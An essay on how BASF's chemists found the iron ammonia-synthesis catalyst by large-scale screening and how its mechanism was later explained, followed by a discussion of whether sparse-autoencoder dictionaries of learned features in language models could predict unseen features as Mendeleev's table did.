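Before chemists had such figures, they could easily misread an experiment. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald offered BASF a process that passed nitrogen and hydrogen over heated iron wire at atmospheric pressure. As Appl (1997) recounts in *The Haber-Bosch Heritage*, Ostwald reported several per cent of ammonia, far more than equilibrium allows. BASF found the error, and he withdrew his patent application.

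Fritz Haber made the first systematic measurements in 1904 and 1905, but his figures were too high. They conflicted with a heat theorem by the physical chemist Walther Nernst, who then made his own measurements at 75 bar. Nernst concluded that an industrial process was not feasible. He probably assumed that the gas would pass over the catalyst only once. Haber proposed condensing the ammonia after each pass and pumping the remaining gas back over the catalyst, so that a low yield per pass would be acceptable if the catalyst worked fast enough.

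Early in 1909 Haber found that finely divided osmium gave about 8% ammonia at 175 bar and 600 °C, about as much as equilibrium allows. But osmium was extremely rare. Bosch (1932), who led the project at BASF, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, that the world had only a few kilograms. Ertl (2007), in *Reactions at Surfaces*, gives 80 kg, still too little to support an industry. BASF bought up the supply anyway. Osmium also forms a volatile oxide on contact with air, so a leak could carry the catalyst away. Haber's other good catalyst, uranium, was easier to buy, but oxygen and water ruined it.

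### Two grams at a time

Bosch gave the catalyst problem to Alwin Mittasch, whose screening programme covered nearly every element. His team packed about 2 g of each material into a removable cartridge, slid it into a small high-pressure reactor, and measured how much ammonia came out. They tested many samples for a long time because a factory could not use a catalyst that lost its activity after a few days. Haber's own apparatus was unsuited to long runs, so BASF redesigned it and eventually ran 24 reactors day and night for years.

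By 1910, according to Appl, the team had tested more than 2,500 formulas in 6,500 runs, an average of about 2.6 runs per formula. Bosch put the eventual total at 20,000 tests. Repetition matters in a search this large because some useless samples may give high readings by mistake. If the chance of such an error were 1%, about 25 of 2,500 useless samples would look promising after one test. If the chemists tested those 25 again independently, an average of only 0.25 useless samples would still look promising.

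Iron did not look like a strong candidate. Bosch, Mittasch and colleagues reviewed the earlier attempts in *Catalytic agent for use in producing ammonia*, a patent application they filed in December 1910. In 1884 William Ramsay and Sydney Young had passed dry nitrogen and hydrogen over red-hot iron filings and detected no ammonia. Others, including Haber, had got small yields from iron, but these yields usually fell with use.

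### A Swedish ore

In November 1909 a sample of magnetite, an iron oxide ore, from Gällivare in Sweden gave an exceptionally high yield. Other samples of nominally the same mineral had failed completely, so Mittasch concluded that something else in the Swedish ore was responsible. His team began adding possible impurities to iron one at a time.

They found many promoters, and also many poisons, which made the iron less active. Here are the elements in the patent application.

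| Effect on iron | Elements |
|---|---|
| Promoters | Lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium, caesium; beryllium, magnesium, calcium, strontium, barium; aluminium; the rare earths; zirconium, thorium; vanadium, niobium, tantalum; chromium, molybdenum, tungsten, uranium; manganese |
| Poisons | Zinc; boron; tin, lead; phosphorus, arsenic, antimony, bismuth; sulphur, selenium, tellurium |

Bosch and colleagues wrote that just 0.2% of aluminium oxide could raise the yield considerably, and that the traces of poison in iron sold as pure could do serious damage. Earlier chemists had often tested iron containing an unknown amount of sulphur without realising it.

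The two lists also follow the periodic table. In its modern layout, every promoter except aluminium is on the left, in the first seven columns or the separate block of rare earths and their heavier relatives. Every poison is on the right, from zinc's column onwards. A chemist could have used this pattern to guess how an untested element would behave, but it would have been a rough guide at best, because patent applicants have good reason to name as many promoters as they can.

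By 1911 the team had a catalyst that BASF could use, made of iron with a few per cent of alumina (aluminium oxide) and a little potassium. The iron catalyst in the patent application gave more than 8% ammonia at 200 atmospheres and 450 to 550 °C, and held that yield for at least several weeks. The search went on until 1922 to make sure of the best composition, but the only further improvement was adding calcium.

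The chemists had reasons for choosing the materials they tested. According to the historian John Beer's encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, Mittasch had spent years studying nitrides, compounds of nitrogen with other elements. He assumed that the catalyst briefly forms a nitride during the reaction, and he knew that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides, so he had reason to try adding oxides such as alumina. Bosch recalled that the chemists had "formed empirically a broadly correct idea" at the outset, and he quoted a German patent of April 1910 in support. According to the patent, the additives probably form a fine skeleton inside the iron that keeps its surface from deteriorating.

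The skeleton idea was largely right about alumina, and the date of the patent shows that Bosch did not invent it with hindsight. But the idea came five months after the result with the Swedish ore, so it may have explained that result rather than led to it. The chemists also did not rely on it much in public. In their American application, they listed several possible reasons why their treatment worked, including the removal of poisons, and did not commit to any of them.

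### Why the larger reactors burst

After finding a catalyst, BASF built larger reactors from steel tubes with walls about 3 cm thick. They held about 1 kg of catalyst, 500 times as much as a cartridge. Bosch put them in a reinforced concrete chamber well away from the busy parts of the works. Two tubes each ran for 80 hours and then burst. Bosch remarked that if he had filled them with osmium, he would have lost the world's supply.

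Bosch first suspected nitrogen, which forms a brittle compound with iron, but analysis found none in the damaged steel. He had started his career as a metallurgist, so he looked at sections of the metal under a microscope. Steel gets its strength from carbon-rich regions scattered through softer iron. In the inner part of the wall, those regions had vanished because hydrogen had seeped into the hot steel and removed the carbon. Bosch thought the hydrogen had also formed a brittle alloy with the iron. Later examination showed that the cracks came mainly from methane, which formed when the hydrogen reacted with the carbon and built up very high pressure inside the metal.

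BASF then tested other metals as a protective lining, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed through. Bosch solved the problem by using separate pieces of steel to contain the gas and withstand the pressure. He fitted a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong steel jacket and drilled small holes through the jacket. Hydrogen that got through the lining escaped through the holes before it could attack the jacket. The lining still became brittle, but the jacket held it in place. This design worked whether the damage came from methane or from a brittle alloy, because it let the hydrogen out either way. The first such reactor dates from March 1911, and BASF's factory began production in September 1913.

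The problem had not appeared in the small reactors because air cooled their outer walls, which carried the pressure. The larger tubes needed heating from outside, so the steel that held the pressure was hot. Mittasch's assay tested catalysts well but was not designed to test steel.

### When screening is worth doing

The assay worked for catalysts because the reaction takes place on the surface of the iron, and a grain of iron in a 2 g cartridge is much like a grain in a factory reactor. The gases, pressure and temperature could also be nearly the same. A larger reactor has different heat flows and stresses, so small-scale results for the reactor walls did not hold at full size. Machine learning researchers run a similar risk when they choose a training method by testing it on small networks.

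The equilibrium figures also helped by giving the chemists a maximum yield, so they could tell how far a sample fell short of a perfect catalyst. Any reading above the maximum had to be a mistake, so a check against the table above would have ruled out Ostwald's result.

Most importantly, the team could detect partial success. Adding either alumina or potassium to iron helps, so they could find one and then look for the other. The impure ore gave them a head start because it was already a useful mixture. If only the finished recipe had produced any ammonia, they might never have found it. With 30 possible additives, testing every pair in iron at five amounts of each would take 10,875 mixtures (435 pairs times 25 combinations of amounts), more than the team's 6,500 runs.

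The BASF chemists could not have known beforehand that a cheap and durable catalyst existed. If osmium had been the best material, 20,000 tests would only have confirmed that.

### How iron makes ammonia

For more than sixty years after the discovery, chemists did not know how the reaction proceeds on the iron. At a meeting in 1974, Paul Emmett, who had studied the reaction for half a century, concluded that the slow step was the attachment of nitrogen to the iron surface. He could not say whether the nitrogen molecule then splits before it reacts with hydrogen. Gerhard Ertl, who was at the meeting, told his students afterwards that they should be able to answer the question.

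Industrial catalysts are too messy to study directly, so Ertl used single crystals of pure iron in a very good vacuum. He let in small amounts of gas and examined the surface with beams of electrons and other methods. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2007* (2007) describes, he found separate nitrogen atoms on the iron, which many chemists had doubted because the bond in a nitrogen molecule is one of the strongest known. To study the later steps he ran the reaction backwards, starting with ammonia. The sequence is as follows:

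1. Hydrogen molecules land on the iron and split into atoms.
2. Nitrogen molecules attach to the iron and also split into atoms.
3. Each nitrogen atom picks up three hydrogen atoms one at a time, forming NH, NH₂ and NH₃.
4. The ammonia leaves the surface.

Splitting nitrogen is the slow step. Ertl found that only about one nitrogen molecule in a million that hit the surface ends up as attached atoms. The rate of such a step has the form

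rate = A × e^(−E/RT),

where E is the energy barrier, T is the temperature, R is a constant, and A reflects how often the molecules are in a position to react. One would expect a high barrier for such a strong bond. On clean iron the barrier is actually low, and the step is slow because A is very small.

The rate of ammonia production depends strongly on how the iron atoms are arranged at the catalyst's surface. Cutting an iron crystal at different angles exposes different faces, which chemists label with three digits. Gabor Somorjai's group found that the (111), (100) and (110) faces produce ammonia at rates in the ratio 418:25:1. The (110) face is the most tightly packed, while the (111) face is more open and exposes iron atoms with seven nearest neighbours, which seem to be especially good at splitting nitrogen.

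The two main promoters are alumina and potassium. Alumina sits between the tiny iron crystals and stops them from fusing, which would reduce the surface area. Potassium gives electrons to nearby iron atoms, so nitrogen molecules bind more strongly, by 10 to 15 kJ per mole, and split more easily. If the barrier to splitting fell by that whole amount, the step would go about 6 to 13 times faster at 700 K (427 °C), by the formula above. Potassium also helps ammonia leave the surface, which frees space for more nitrogen.

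This is a fully mechanistic theory. Researchers tested it by putting the measured rates of the separate steps into a model and calculating how much ammonia industrial plants should produce. Ertl showed that the calculated output matched the actual output almost exactly, even though many of the measurements came from clean crystals at pressures far below those in a plant.

Calculating the rate from quantum mechanics alone is harder. *Ammonia Synthesis from First-Principles Calculations*, by Honkala, Hellman and colleagues, came within a factor of 3 to 20 of the measured rate for a ruthenium catalyst. That is impressive for a calculation of this kind, but in a factory a difference of 20% would matter.

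In 2024, researchers used X-rays at the German laboratory DESY to examine working catalysts at higher pressures than before. They found that the iron stays metallic while it makes ammonia and does not turn into a nitride, so Mittasch's guiding assumption was wrong, at least if he meant an ordinary nitride. They also found that, at lower temperatures, the slow step on iron is adding hydrogen to the nitrogen, not splitting it.

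### Neither too weak nor too strong

The mechanism explains why some metals are better catalysts than others. A metal that binds nitrogen weakly hardly helps it to split. One that binds nitrogen strongly splits it quickly but then holds on to the atoms, which fill the surface and block more nitrogen from splitting. Splitting a molecule takes two free neighbouring places, so the overall rate is roughly the speed of splitting multiplied by the square of the fraction of the surface that is free. Here are three imaginary metals.

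| How the metal binds nitrogen | Relative speed of splitting | Free share of surface | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 1 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Moderately | 20 | 50% | 5 |
| Strongly | 400 | 2% | 0.16 |

A graph of the rate against binding strength rises to a peak and falls again, so chemists call it a volcano curve. The general idea is older and is named after the French chemist Paul Sabatier. Logadottir, Rod and colleagues gave it a firmer basis for ammonia in *The Brønsted-Evans-Polanyi Relation and the Volcano Plot for Ammonia Synthesis*. They calculated that the barrier to splitting nitrogen falls almost linearly as a metal's bond with nitrogen atoms gets stronger. Chemists can therefore largely predict a metal's rate from the strength of that bond. Iron, ruthenium and osmium are near the peak. Molybdenum binds nitrogen too strongly, and cobalt and nickel bind it too weakly.

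This number changes fairly steadily across the periodic table, which suggests that chemists could design catalysts by interpolating between elements, much as Mendeleev did to predict the properties of undiscovered ones. Jacobsen, Dahl and colleagues (2001) described this approach in *Catalyst Design by Interpolation in the Periodic Table*. If molybdenum binds nitrogen too strongly and cobalt too weakly, a surface with both might bind it about as strongly as the much rarer metals at the peak.

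Like Mendeleev's averages, this depends on a property that changes in even steps, as nitrogen binding seems to. *Optimization of High Entropy Alloy Catalyst for Ammonia Decomposition and Ammonia Synthesis* (2021) reports calculations showing that, in alloys of several metals, the average binding energy of nitrogen changes almost perfectly linearly with the amount of cobalt. *Highly efficient decomposition of ammonia using high-entropy alloy catalysts* describes an earlier experiment that tested such alloys on the reverse reaction, the breakdown of ammonia. The rate peaked at about 25% cobalt and 45% molybdenum.

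The cobalt–molybdenum catalyst is less clearly a successful prediction than it looks. In May 2000, more than a year before the interpolation paper came out, Jacobsen (2000) reported in *Novel class of ammonia synthesis catalysts* that a caesium-promoted cobalt–molybdenum nitride was more active than commercial iron. Jacobsen led both papers, so the interpolation cannot count as a blind forecast. The nitride also may not work for the reason the interpolation suggests. According to the calculations in *A comparative analysis of the mechanisms of ammonia synthesis on various catalysts*, nitrogen molecules attach where nitrogen atoms are missing from the nitride, and pick up hydrogen before they split. A later experiment provided a fairer test by using a uniform cobalt–molybdenum alloy, which was also a good catalyst.

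Promoters can overturn the ranking of metals. Hagen, Barfod and colleagues (2003), in *Ammonia synthesis with barium-promoted iron–cobalt alloys supported on carbon*, found that adding barium made cobalt more than a hundred times as active. With barium, cobalt alone was by far their best catalyst, ahead of every mixture that contained iron. The volcano curve for pure metals does not predict this, since cobalt is on its weak-binding side, which suggests that mixing in iron would help. The 2025 review *Ammonia Synthesis over Transition Metal Catalysts* describes the curve as useful for interpreting trends but often not enough to design the best catalyst, because it leaves out many of the reaction's steps.

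The method has done well elsewhere. *Computational Design of Catalysts with Experimental Validation* describes a volcano curve for oxidising ammonia with electricity. The curve correctly ranked iridium and a platinum–iridium alloy above platinum, and researchers then used it to choose new iridium-free alloys, which they made and tested.

### What the mechanism added in practice

In *Transcript from an interview with Gerhard Ertl* (2007), an interviewer asked Ertl whether understanding the process had made any practical difference. He answered that the Danish company Haldor Topsoe was using the measured rates to design its ammonia plants. This benefit is in the design of the plant rather than the catalyst. A more active catalyst would let plants run at lower pressure, which would reduce the energy needed to compress the gas. In a modern plant of the 1990s, compression took about 300 kWh per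 tonne of ammonia.

Ruthenium is the best case for theory. Brown, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) describe how the catalyst was developed in *The Genesis and Development of the Commercial BP Doubly Promoted Catalyst*. In the 1960s they and others at the oil company BP studied nickel crystals and found that substances such as sulphur can rearrange a metal's surface atoms. This led them to a catalyst for a reaction of hexane, made of platinum and an alkali metal on carbon. It never reached the market, but it led them to ruthenium with an alkali metal on carbon, which catalyses ammonia production. The best version is about 20 times as active as commercial iron, and the engineering firm Kellogg brought it to market in 1990.

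Surface science clearly helped here, but BP did not deduce ruthenium from the ammonia mechanism, which Ertl had not yet established when BP began this work. Theory and screening can also work together. *The ammonia-synthesis catalyst of the next generation* (2001) describes ruthenium catalysts with barium, found by testing many samples in parallel, with existing knowledge to guide the choice.

Cobalt is a weaker case because iron catalysts containing it were on sale 36 years before the calculation that favoured it. In 1984 the British company ICI introduced an iron catalyst with added cobalt that was about twice as active by volume as the standard one. In 2020 Fuller, Fortunelli and colleagues calculated how 49 metals would affect one face of iron, in *Discovery of Dramatically Improved Ammonia Synthesis Catalysts through Hierarchical High-Throughput Catalyst Screening*. They concluded that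 cobalt was the most promising and would make the reaction 2.8 times faster. The agreement with ICI's catalyst gives the calculation some support.

*Reaction Mechanisms, Kinetics, and Improved Catalysts for Ammonia Synthesis*, published in 2022, extended this approach to the (111) face and predicted larger speedups. At 400 °C and 20 atmospheres, adding cobalt just below the surface should make the reaction 8 times faster, nickel 16 times and silicon 43 times. To save computing time, the method checks only 4 of the 12 important steps for each candidate, then works through the full mechanism for the best ones. The paper estimates the error in its energy barriers at about 0.04 electronvolts, which changes a rate by a factor of two at this temperature. The predicted speedup for cobalt on the other face is therefore only just outside the margin of error, while the one for silicon is far outside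 it.

Many industrial catalysts already contain silicon, but in oxides rather than among the iron atoms, so they don't test the prediction. *Promotional Effect of Mn On NH3 Synthesis Over Inverse Iron Catalyst* (2026) provides more relevant evidence on nickel and cobalt. It reports reaction rates at 400 °C for iron with added manganese, cobalt, molybdenum or nickel. Manganese was the best, at almost five times the rate of iron alone, so nickel and cobalt fell well short of the forecast factors of 16 and 8. This is evidence against the forecasts but doesn't refute them, because the theory assumes that the added atoms are in a specific layer of a specific crystal face, and the experimenters did not control where the atoms went.

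### What is still in the reactor

Even the ordinary industrial catalyst was only partly understood until recently. Haber wrote to Mittasch that the action of the promoters was "enigmatic". To investigate it, Sandoval-Díaz, Blume and colleagues watched a commercial catalyst under an electron microscope for 300 hours as hydrogen and nitrogen turned its iron oxide into metal and it began to make ammonia (*Decoding technical multi-promoted ammonia synthesis catalysts*, 2025).

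The most important changes took place during this activation. The iron became a porous mass of tiny crystals. The aluminium, silicon and calcium combined into minerals like those in cement. These minerals seem to hold the pores open and keep the crystals apart. Potassium spread over the iron in a form the researchers call "ammonia K", which is probably scattered potassium hydroxide. Much of it reverted when the catalyst cooled, which helps explain why earlier studies of used catalysts had missed it.

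Ertl, working from single crystals, held that the (111) face is responsible for the activity of the industrial catalyst. Sandoval-Díaz and colleagues argue that no single crystal face can explain a material that lasts 7 to 10 years in a factory, and that mobile potassium evens out the differences between faces. They probably have the better case on durability, since a clean crystal has no promoters to keep it porous. The question of activity seems more open, because their microscope worked at 22 pascals, several hundred thousand times below the pressure in a plant, and they inferred the identity of the potassium species indirectly, though they found similar structures in a sample that had made ammonia at 90 bar.

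Manufacturers have changed the recipe a little. A catalyst made from wüstite, another iron oxide, was developed in China and went on sale in 2005, and Sandoval-Díaz and colleagues consider it more effective than the magnetite version. But most ammonia plants still use iron with small amounts of promoters, according to *Structure–Activity Relationships in RuCs/MgO Catalysts During Ammonia Synthesis* (2025). Ruthenium is more active but much more expensive. Topsoe, which sells competing iron catalysts, calls the ruthenium process commercially unviable in a Fertilizer Focus article (2025).

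The shortcomings of theory explain only part of this. Iron was already near the top of the volcano, so other cheap metals offered limited room for improvement, and a company with a working plant needs a strong reason to replace its catalyst. Still, Mittasch's trials had already covered many of the possibilities. Manganese, the best additive in the 2026 experiment, is on the list of promoters he and Bosch submitted to the American patent office in 1910.

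## Whether an inventory of learned features can predict features not yet seen

Mendeleev predicted several undiscovered elements from a list of 63. Researchers have much longer lists of the features in neural networks. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a dictionary of about 34 million items on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models.

Gaps in an inventory of learned features could be as informative as those in the periodic table only if the features didn't depend on who extracted them, recurred across networks, and could be arranged by some quantity like atomic weight.

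### How researchers extract features

The obvious units are neurons, the individual activations inside a layer. Many researchers gave up on them because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

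Here is a tiny example, with one activation h that stores two features:

h = French − dog.

Suppose a layer stores two features in one number by subtracting the second from the first. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so French text gives 1 and text about dogs gives −1. The next layer can recover the French feature by setting negative values to zero, and the dog feature by flipping the sign first. French text about dogs gives 0, so neither feature can be recovered. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of texts, this happens in only one text in 10,000. A 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explains that this readout becomes nearly perfect as the features get rarer. A linear readout, with no cut-off at zero, always leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

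In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, many features can share space by pointing in directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate them again. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations in the layer. The encoder multiplies h by a table of weights W₁, adds a constant for each item, and applies σ, which in the simplest version sets negative results to zero. The result, z, holds the activity of every item in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each item's activity by that item's direction, a column of W₂, and adds everything up to get ĥ, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

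loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the items' activities).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with strength α. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more items than dimensions could rebuild the activations in infinitely many ways. The popular TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active items for each token (a word or part of a word). For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions per layer, a typical dictionary has 16,384 items and keeps 64 per token.

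Researchers then have to work out what each item means. Usually a language model reads the passages that activate the item most and writes a short description. Researchers test the description by checking whether it predicts which new passages will activate the item.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of BERT, a Google language model. They found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of sets of random sentences. In a more recent experiment, dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored 0.87 on automated description tests, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The strongest examples may also be unrepresentative. *Comments on Anthropic's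 Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of Claude's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

Changing a feature's activity is a stronger test than describing when it is active. Templeton and colleagues fixed chosen features at high values and found that Claude's output changed in ways that matched the descriptions, although they tuned the strengths by hand and reported selected successes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a good description shows that a feature's activity correlates with some property of the text, while an intervention shows that changing the feature changes behaviour under the tested conditions. Neither kind of evidence rules out other dictionaries that would pass the same tests.

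### What counts as one feature

Enlarging the dictionary often divides a feature into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for apostrophes where a larger one has several, each for apostrophes in a different context. Chemists would have had a similar problem if the number of elements they found had depended on the precision of their balances.

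Splitting might reveal finer distinctions that the network makes, but it can also lower the loss when there are none. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data drawn from two clusters, so there were exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed items had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two at almost any reasonable penalty strength.

Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps in an inventory. Suppose a network has one direction for words that start with S and another for the word "short", and both are present when it processes "short". An accurate dictionary uses two items, each with activity 1, for a total penalty of 2. A different dictionary can build the S direction into its item for "short" and leave the S item inactive. It reconstructs the activations just as well, with a penalty of only 1.

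This happens in real models too. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an item that detects words beginning with S but doesn't activate on "short". Another item, specific to "short", carries the information about the first letter. When they switched that item off, the model's internal score for the correct letter relative to the wrong ones fell by more than 6 points, while no other item changed it by as much as 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the rate of absorption reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size. A researcher who noticed that the S item skips "short" could therefore mistake a gap in the dictionary for a gap in what the network has learned.

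Leask and colleagues asked whether these dictionaries find canonical units, which are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They took items from a large dictionary that had no close match in a small one and added them to the small one. This cut the reconstruction error by about 10%, so the small dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variation in those directions using about four of its own items for each, which suggests that many of the GPT-2 dictionary's items are compounds. This second result is weaker because it concerns only the directions, not how the network uses them.

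In a few settings, researchers know in advance what a dictionary should find, so they can check how much it misses. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of the same size. Two popular designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the directions, while another design, TopK, found 99.9%. When the features differed widely in frequency, as they probably do in language, the designs recovered between 7% and 43%. In a network trained on chess games, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on a measure of whether they had items matching properties of the board. Probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property named in advance, scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the dictionaries missed about half of the board information in the activations.

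### How often the same features come back

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, so a simple test is to train it again from a different random seed and compare the items. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that two dictionaries of 131,000 items shared only 30% of them. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

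Other experiments gave higher figures. Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of the items in a dictionary of just 3,072. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2. It counted two items as the same if their directions were less than about 46° apart. That is close in 768 dimensions, where random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold with three dictionaries for Pythia-70m, a small open model.

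| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Active items per token | Recurring items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | not comparable | 30% shared across seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 52% in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 64 | 64% in all three runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 128 | 56% in all three runs |
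| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | 256 | 3% in all three runs |

The last three rows describe the same layer of the same network. Changing one setting of the autoencoder lowered the share of recurring items from 64% to 3%, partly because most items in the last case were hardly ever active. Longer training increases recurrence only up to a point, and in GPT-2 about 8% of items still recurred in almost no other run after 10 billion tokens.

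The recurring items do seem to reflect something in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable items from the reconstruction did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable items mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, against 11% for stable items, which more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. The best evidence is a control with an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Its dictionaries had almost no stable items, yet many of the items they did contain still got good scores for their descriptions. Stability therefore reflects a difference between trained and untrained networks that the description scores miss.

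The unstable items rarely recur individually, but as a group they occupy nearly the same region of the space each time, so they are not pure noise. Different sets of directions can describe the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a single plane. The dictionaries found the plane reliably but recovered an individual item from it only about a quarter of the time. For features like these, the plane may be a better unit for an inventory than any direction in it.

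Lim and colleagues predicted which items would recur, using six measurements from a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable item, their classifier ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most useful measurement was crowding, or how close an item's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded items recurred most, although the researchers had expected isolated items to, because every run would have to find them.

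This regularity also held on networks that were not used to find it. The classifier fitted to Pythia-70m scored 82% on Pythia-410m, almost as well as one fitted to that model directly. On GPT-2 it scored 77%, but only with the measurements rescaled to suit GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 41%, worse than guessing. I would not call this a Mendeleev-style prediction, because the classifier predicts only whether a known feature will turn up again, not what unseen features exist.

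Evidence across different models is more limited. Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that dictionaries for different language models have similar overall structure, especially in the middle layers. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues reanalyzed networks' representations more broadly. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent overall similarity disappeared, but the networks still tended to place the same inputs close together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns, based on the work on seeds, that a description of an unstable item from one run may not apply to any item in another.

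### In search of an atomic weight

The best candidate for an ordering variable is how often a concept appears in the training data. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature. Common concepts had one in every dictionary, and rarer concepts had one only in the larger dictionaries. A concept had a roughly even chance of having its own feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features that were ever active, about 12 million in the largest dictionary. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active features to have a roughly even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

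Claude could name all the London boroughs, but only about 60% of them had a feature in the largest dictionary. The missing ones look like a set of gaps. The rule implies that a bigger dictionary would include more of them, starting with the boroughs people write about most. That prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, so it would be a fair test of the rule. But the gaps can be identified from a map of London, without any prediction from the features already found.

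Later studies have mostly tested related claims. Korznikov and colleagues found that, in artificial data, the directions two popular designs recovered were almost all among the most frequent. Frequency is much worse at predicting which items recur across seeds. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone scored 61% for Pythia-70m and 49% for GPT-2, where guessing would give 50%.

Frequency is also much less informative about a concept than atomic weight was about an element. Two concepts that each appear once in a million tokens may have nothing else in common. Frequency can suggest when a feature will appear in a dictionary, but the researcher has to supply the concept.

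The time at which a feature forms is another possibility. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries at seven points during the training of two Pythia models. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. A classifier using only activity patterns from the first 1% of training ranked a future survivor above another feature 80% of the time in one model and 83% in the other. Around a third of the survivors were already weakly active before training began, so some of this success may come from the random starting weights.

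Some families of features have an internal order. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle in the activations, as do the months. A researcher who had located six of the days could estimate where the seventh lies by interpolation, much as Mendeleev estimated the properties of missing elements. However, the order comes from the calendar, so the researcher would already know which day was missing. The circle also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. GPT-2 has a clear circle of days but answered only 8 of 49 questions about them correctly.

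Ordinary dictionaries tend to hide such patterns because they break a curve into many short pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's dictionaries represented years with some items for decades and others for the final digit. They could regroup the items for colours, days and temperatures by which ones were active together, even where the items' directions gave no clear grouping. Mendeleev similarly grouped elements by the compounds they form.

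### Features predicted before anyone found them

The clearest predictions concern small networks that learn arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had learned this task and found that it represents each number a by waves such as cos(2πka/p), where p is the size of the dial and k is a whole-number frequency. Researchers call these Fourier features. They suit the task because of the identity

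cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which turns adding two numbers into multiplying and subtracting waves. Nobody needed an inventory to find them, but nobody had derived them from a theory of training either.

A later theory made a new prediction about the order in which a network learns features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks that start with very small weights. In such networks the error stays level, drops suddenly as a neuron becomes active, then levels off again. While a neuron is inactive, its growth depends on its utility, the average product of its output and the remaining error. The next neuron to become active is the first to accumulate enough utility. For modular addition, this implies that the network learns the frequencies one at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding of the numbers, and experiments matched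 this order.

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of operations that combine by fixed rules. Another is the set of six ways to turn or flip an equilateral triangle so that it fits its own outline. Every finite group has a known list of irreducible representations, the simplest sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the operations combine. For clock arithmetic, these are the Fourier waves. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks would use these representations for other groups too, and found them inside trained networks. Later teams disagreed about how the networks use them.

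He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, then proved a version of this for any finite group. In their two-layer network, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror-image partner, if it has one) and loses all the others. The triangle's symmetry group has only two nontrivial irreducible representations. One records only whether the triangle has been flipped, and the other describes its turns and flips in the plane. For groups where order doesn't matter, such as clock arithmetic, they also proved that the representation that is strongest in a neuron at the start is almost always the one that remains.

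This resembles the valence rules more than the periodic table. The mathematics gives a complete list of possible features before training starts, and a neuron that settled on a mixture of them would refute the prediction. But an inventory of learned features supplied only the first hint. The list comes from a classification of groups that mathematicians worked out long before anyone trained a neural network, and nobody has a comparable list of the operations that make up English. The proof comes from a mechanistic theory of training, and it assumes that the network is trained on every possible sum and that its neurons use a squaring function.

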